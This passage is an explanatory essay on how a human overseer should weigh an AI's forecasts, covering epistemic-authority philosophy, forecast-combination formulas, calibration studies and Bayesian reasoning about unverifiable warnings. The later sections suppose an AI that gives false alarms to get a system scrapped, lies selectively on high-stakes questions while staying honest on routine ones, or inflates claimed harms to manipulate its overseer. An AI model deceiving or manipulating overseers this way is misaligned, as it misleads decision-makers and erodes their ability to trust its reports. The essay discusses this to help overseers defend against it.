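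An easier protection is for the director to control who hears the forecast. If only she reads it, the staff can't react by looking for other jobs, and she can ask separately what will happen if she stops the project and what will happen if she continues. A bank regulator can also receive forecasts in private, but they stay private only until it acts on them, because customers who see it preparing for a run will infer that it expects one.

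## Deciding how much weight to give the forecast

Even with a clear question, a complete log and a fair baseline, the director has to turn the AI's 80% and her own 30% into a single judgment. Philosophers who study expert authority disagree about whether her 30% should count at all.

### Replacing one's own judgment

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that someone else's belief should sometimes replace my own reasons on a question, not just add to them. This applies when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself, which makes that person an authority for me. Philosophers call this view preemption. The authority need not be a person, and Zagzebski counts satellite navigation systems as authorities.

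The usual argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns track records. Suppose the AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the director answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If she always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she instead goes with her own answer in half of the disagreements, with no way to tell which half to choose, she is right only 80% of the time.

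The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that the director could also suspend judgment in some of these cases, and so avoid some errors. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgment too, and that when it does, the director would still do best to copy it. A forecaster that gives probabilities already does something like suspending judgment whenever it gives a probability of 50%.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives what seems a stronger argument. Experts have usually already considered the evidence that a layperson has. Suppose the director's 30% rests on the supplier's reassuring monthly reports, and the AI has read the same reports and still forecasts 80%. If she moves back toward 30% because of the reports, she counts them twice and gives them more weight than a better judge did.

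The argument fails if she has reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on something outside its field, or that equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two of these probably apply to the hospital forecast. The director remembers conversations that were never recorded in the files, and well-informed people often disagree about events years away. Grundmann also accepts that weak evidence of expertise only partly displaces a layperson's own reasons, and an AI with no track record on hospital projects offers only weak evidence.

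Preemption also requires more trust in an adviser than in an instrument. Baril, reviewing Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, explains that believing something because another person said it requires trusting that person's sincerity as well as their accuracy. Zagzebski presumes sincerity because each of us naturally tells the truth unless we have a special reason not to, and other people are basically like us. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI, whose habits of speech come from training that the director knows little about.

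### Adding the forecast to one's own reasons

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies the rival "total evidence" view to AI. On this view, users should weigh an AI's output, however strong a reason it is, with their other reasons. Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts. People may assume that a system with impressive results has already taken into account everything they know, and its output may give no sign of doubt to warn them when it hasn't. A doctor who accepts an AI's unexplained diagnosis also gives up their own reasons for a belief and gets no others in return.

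Lange's user defers by default to an AI with an established advantage, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The best argument for this view is that an overseer can sometimes beat a better forecaster. Suppose that in four of the 34 disagreements, the director knows a fact that the AI has never seen, and she is right in three of the four. If she overrules the AI only in those four cases, her accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

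Preemptionists can accept this example, because Grundmann's argument doesn't apply to evidence the expert lacks. Lange tells users to defer when none of the four circumstances holds. So the two sides give much the same instructions in clear cases, but they differ over reasons the AI has already considered. The director can often find out which reasons those are. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing reason and asking for a new assessment, which is easier with an AI than with a busy human expert. If the director tells the AI about an unrecorded conversation and the forecast drops to 60%, she has used her evidence without guessing how much it should count.

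Lange concluded that few current AI systems deserve this kind of deference and that narrow medical-imaging tools come closest. He asks for sustained accuracy in the field, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. The best forecasting systems have since shown sustained accuracy on public questions that resolve within months, but the director's AI still doesn't meet his accuracy requirement on a private two-year project. She needs arithmetic to decide how to use the 80% forecast once she has withheld full deference, which Lange doesn't address.

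### The best weight

Suppose the director and the AI both estimate how many months late each project will finish. Neither is biased, but her errors have a standard deviation of 2 months and the AI's have a standard deviation of 1. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the weight on the AI that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_H^2 - \rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}$$

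where *σ* with a subscript *H* is the human's standard deviation and *σ* with an *A* is the AI's. With no correlation, the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. Her estimate is much worse than the AI's but still deserves a fifth of the weight, because her errors partly cancel the AI's. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1 − 2), or 1, and she should simply adopt the AI's number. Preemption is therefore exactly right when the correlation equals the ratio of the AI's standard deviation to hers.

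Above that point the formula gives the AI's estimate a weight of more than 1, so she should move past that estimate, away from her own. This is because, if the same optimistic reports mislead both of them, and mislead her more, the gap between their estimates shows which way the AI is probably wrong. She would need to know the correlation very well to risk this.

The table gives the standard deviation of the combined error, in months.

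| Weight on the AI | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice between 0.8 and 1 matters little here. The usual weight of about 0.3 is a serious mistake because it makes her errors about 50% larger than the AI's. This is true only because the AI is twice as precise as she is. If she were twice as precise as the AI, 0.3 would be slightly too high.

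*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces this approach to John Bates and Clive Granger, who in 1969 proposed several ways of estimating such weights from past errors. In later tests on many more forecasts, methods that ignored correlations did better than methods that tried to allow for them, because past data usually give poor estimates of correlations. In the example, ignoring the correlation would give a weight of 0.8, which makes her combined forecast only slightly less accurate even if the true correlation is 0.5.

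For probabilities, she can get the weight from Brier scores. The earlier formula for the score of a blended forecast implies that the best weight on the AI is

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - A}{2D}$$

where *H* is her score, *A* is the AI's, and *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. If they are equally accurate, she should take the midpoint. If the AI's score is better by *D* or more, she should replace her forecast with the AI's.

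Suppose she and the AI have each forecast 100 short-run events in her hospitals, and she scored 0.21, the AI scored 0.19, and *D* was 0.05. The best weight for the AI is then 0.7, but with only 100 questions, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.22. The usual 95% interval runs from below 0.3 to above 1, so her data fit both a cautious adjustment and complete preemption. Some of the methods in *Forecast combinations* handle this uncertainty by moving estimated weights closer to equal. If she moves halfway back to 0.5, she gives the AI a weight of 0.6 and ends at 60%, exactly her threshold for stopping the project.

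### Overseers who misjudge themselves

The weight also depends on how good the overseer is, and people are poor judges of that. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw an AI's probability beside half the photographs. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best. It would have ranked in the top 6% of people working alone.

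The AI's help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Even so, 68% of the participants who had it were less accurate than if they had copied the AI every time. In principle, someone who weighs two estimates well should be at least as accurate as the better one. Despite its philosophical faults, preemption would have made most of these participants more accurate.

Much of the problem was overconfidence. Caplin and colleagues had people judge photographs without AI help and measured each person's calibration by the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points, and 79.5% of people were overconfident. Among people who were equally accurate on their own, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI. People who were inaccurate but knew it gained the most, at nearly 10 points.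 Confident people did worse mainly when the AI was right, while unconfident people did worse mainly when it was wrong.

The study did not randomly assign people to be well calibrated, so some related trait could explain part of the difference, although the difference remained after adjusting for scores on a reasoning test. Guessing ages is also different from forecasting. Still, the lesson is easy for the director to apply. She should score her own forecasts along with the AI's, because the formula uses both scores and a manager who has never been scored will probably give her own forecasts too much weight.

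She might also test the AI by arguing with it, on the assumption that it will keep a well-founded claim and drop a guess. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 language models to scripted challenges such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies. They apologised in a third of them, but kept the claim in 59% of those, so an apology doesn't reliably mean that a model has dropped its claim.

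The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. How firmly an AI holds to a forecast therefore depends on which model it is, and its firmness is evidence of foresight only if that model holds firm more often when it is right. The director could check this by recording each forecast before and after a challenge that contains no new information, then scoring both versions against the outcome.

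### A warning that nobody can test

All of these methods need a track record. Suppose instead that the AI warns that a hidden fault in the new records system will one day silently corrupt patients' drug records. It can't show its evidence or suggest an early sign to watch for, and it says the harm will be done by the time anyone notices. It advises scrapping the system.

She can still reason about the warning with Bayes' rule, by asking how often she would hear it if the fault were real and how often if it weren't. Say that one system in 100 has such a fault. An honest AI with good foresight would warn her about 90% of the real faults, and would also raise a false alarm about 1% of sound systems. After a warning from such an AI, the probability of a fault is

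$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.0090}{0.0189} \approx 48\%$$

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI would give this warning whatever it believed. It might want the system scrapped, its seller might profit from a replacement, or its training might have taught it to sound alarms. It would then warn her about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 92%, of real faults, and about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 20.8%, of sound systems. The probability of a fault becomes

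$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.92}{0.01 \times 0.92 + 0.99 \times 0.208} \approx 4\%$$

The drop is steepest at the start, so even a small doubt about the AI's motives matters.

| Chance that the AI would warn regardless | Probability of a fault after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |

Better foresight would hardly raise the probability that a fault is real when the AI warns of one. If the AI detected every fault and never raised an honest false alarm, but still had a 20% chance of warning whether or not there was a fault, that probability would be only 4.8%. A long record of honesty on routine questions doesn't help much either, since an AI could answer those honestly and lie only in a case like this.

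Independent warnings help. If a second AI with the same properties, built and sold by people with no connection to the first, gave the same warning without having seen the first one, the probability would rise to about 17%. A third independent warning would raise it to 47%. Three copies of one model would leave it near 4% because they are not independent.

The inputs are guesses, and nobody can measure the 20%, but the director can still work out which guesses would change her decision. If corrupted records would do $20 million of harm and scrapping the system would cost $5 million, she should scrap it if the probability of a fault is above 25%. In the table, that probability is 31% when the chance of an automatic warning is 1%, and 13% when it is 5%. She would therefore have to be almost sure that the AI is honest on this question before she followed its advice.

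### The true prophet

An obvious objection is that an AI may some day foresee a real disaster that no human can see, and have no way to prove it. An overseer who reasons like this will then let the disaster happen.

Grundmann shows that a claim can seem outrageous to a layperson and still be true, which gives the objection some force. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lifts it evenly all the way round, it will sit 1.9 metres above the ground. Most people guess almost zero. An overseer who rejected every claim that struck her as absurd would reject this one. She would also be wrong to give the hidden fault a prior probability of zero, because then no evidence could change her mind.

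She still shouldn't ignore the warning. By Bayes' rule, it raises her estimate of the chance of a fault fourfold, to 4%, which puts the expected harm at about $860,000. She shouldn't scrap the system, but she should pay $50,000 for offline copies of the drug records if they would prevent most of the damage. She also can't check the warning as easily as a surprising mathematical claim, which anyone can verify by dividing 12 metres by 2π.

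The objection is right that this policy will sometimes fail. Among 100,000 systems like hers, 1,000 would have the fault. The AI would flag 920 of those and about 20,600 sound ones. If she can't distinguish the 920 from the rest, she has to treat all the flagged systems alike, and scrapping more than 21,000 systems would cost far more than the faults. Correct warnings will therefore get less weight than they deserve when they come with no evidence that a false warning couldn't also have. False warnings cause this problem, and the remedy is to look for evidence they would lack, such as an early indicator or an independent warning.

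### Stakes without limit

An AI that wanted the system scrapped could also strengthen its case by describing a worse disaster. A 4% chance of $20 million in harm doesn't justify spending $5 million, but a 4% chance of $200 million in harm does.

Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In one telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an immense reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the mugger can keep raising the reward, and if Pascal's doubts don't grow as fast as the reward does, he will eventually have to hand over the wallet. In the same way, if an overseer multiplies probabilities by stakes, a speaker can talk them into anything by claiming the stakes are large enough.

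One reply is that larger claims deserve lower probabilities. A manipulator can name a large number as easily as a small one, so the more extreme the claimed stakes, the more likely it is that the AI would have given the warning even if there were no fault. If that chance reached 99%, the warning would leave the probability of a fault almost unchanged at 1%. Such a warning should not change what she does, because she would have had the same reason to act without it.

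This deals with the message but not the whole problem, since 1% of an unlimited harm is still unlimited. The prior must also shrink as the claimed harm grows. A person can reasonably think that one records system in 100 has a fault that could do $20 million of harm, but not $20 billion. If the probability falls faster than the claimed harm rises, exaggerating the harm weakens the mugger's case. But nobody has shown that a reasonable person's probabilities must always fall that fast.

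Other replies also have problems. An overseer could cap how bad she considers any outcome, but then she would see little difference between disasters near the cap. She could ignore probabilities below, say, one in a million. But a million separate risks of that size add up to a serious one, and whether she ignored it would depend on how somebody had divided it up. She could also point out that another AI might make the unverified claim that scrapping the system will cause an even greater disaster. That helps only if she finds the two claims about equally credible.

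Even without a full solution, she can limit the damage by deciding in advance how much she will spend on warnings that nobody can check. But she shouldn't use the mugging as an excuse to dismiss every serious risk. A 4% chance is not tiny, and the evidence for dangers such as a pandemic or a hospital fire doesn't depend on the word of whoever is asking her to act.

### A procedure for the overseer

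These arguments and the earlier evidence suggest five steps. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, but don't seem to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record her own estimate before seeing the AI's | Partly tested | It shows how far the AI moved her, but not that she forecasts better |
| See the AI's record before its argument | Partly tested | Feedback reduces reliance on bad advisers, but the order is untested |
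| Defer only on kinds of question where the AI has a record | Only reasoned | Skill often fails to carry over to new kinds of question |
| Defer less when the action is hard to reverse | Only reasoned | Follows from the value of waiting for evidence |
| Seek independent forecasts | Tested | Averages usually beat individual forecasters |

The evidence for recording an estimate first is mixed, since the people in Ming's pilot who used an AI to confirm their own guess did worst. The director should therefore ask the AI what would make her estimate wrong, not whether it agrees. Making an estimate may also be worthwhile in itself. Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill they need to notice an AI's mistakes. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in the process, and cites work by Tetlock and colleagues in which forecasting tournaments tended to reduce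 participants' political polarisation.

The feedback experiments showed why the track record matters, but nobody has compared people who saw it before the argument with people who saw it afterward. The reason to look at the record first is that a fluent argument is hard to forget.

### What the director does

The director wrote down her own estimate of 30% before she read the AI's message. She then looks at the AI's record on 100 short-run questions, which supports giving its forecasts a weight of about 0.6 on similar questions. But whether the project will fail by the end of next year is a longer-run question, so she goes back to equal weights, which gives 55%.

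She asks for a third forecast from a manager at another hospital group who has replaced a similar system. The manager sees the project's files but not the other two forecasts, and says 60%. She has no record of which of the three forecasters is more accurate on this sort of question, so she averages their forecasts and gets about 57%, a little below her threshold of 60%.

A probability this close to her threshold is a poor reason to do anything irreversible. Her threshold implies that wrongly stopping the project costs 1.5 times as much as wrongly continuing it. Suppose those costs are $3 million and $2 million. At 57%, her expected loss is about $1.13 million if she continues and $1.30 million if she stops.

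She could also wait for the June audit of the clinic that is testing the system. Suppose the auditor's chance of finding paper copies is again 80% if the project is going to fail and 40% if it isn't. Finding copies would raise her estimate of the chance of failure to 72%, and she would stop. Finding none would lower it to 30%, and she would continue. Her expected loss under this plan is about $750,000, so waiting is worth nearly $390,000, less whatever the delay costs.

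She asks the supplier to put off the next stage of the work until July, which will cost $100,000. She writes down what she will do after each result of the audit, so that neither she nor the AI can reinterpret the result afterward. She also enters all three forecasts in the log.
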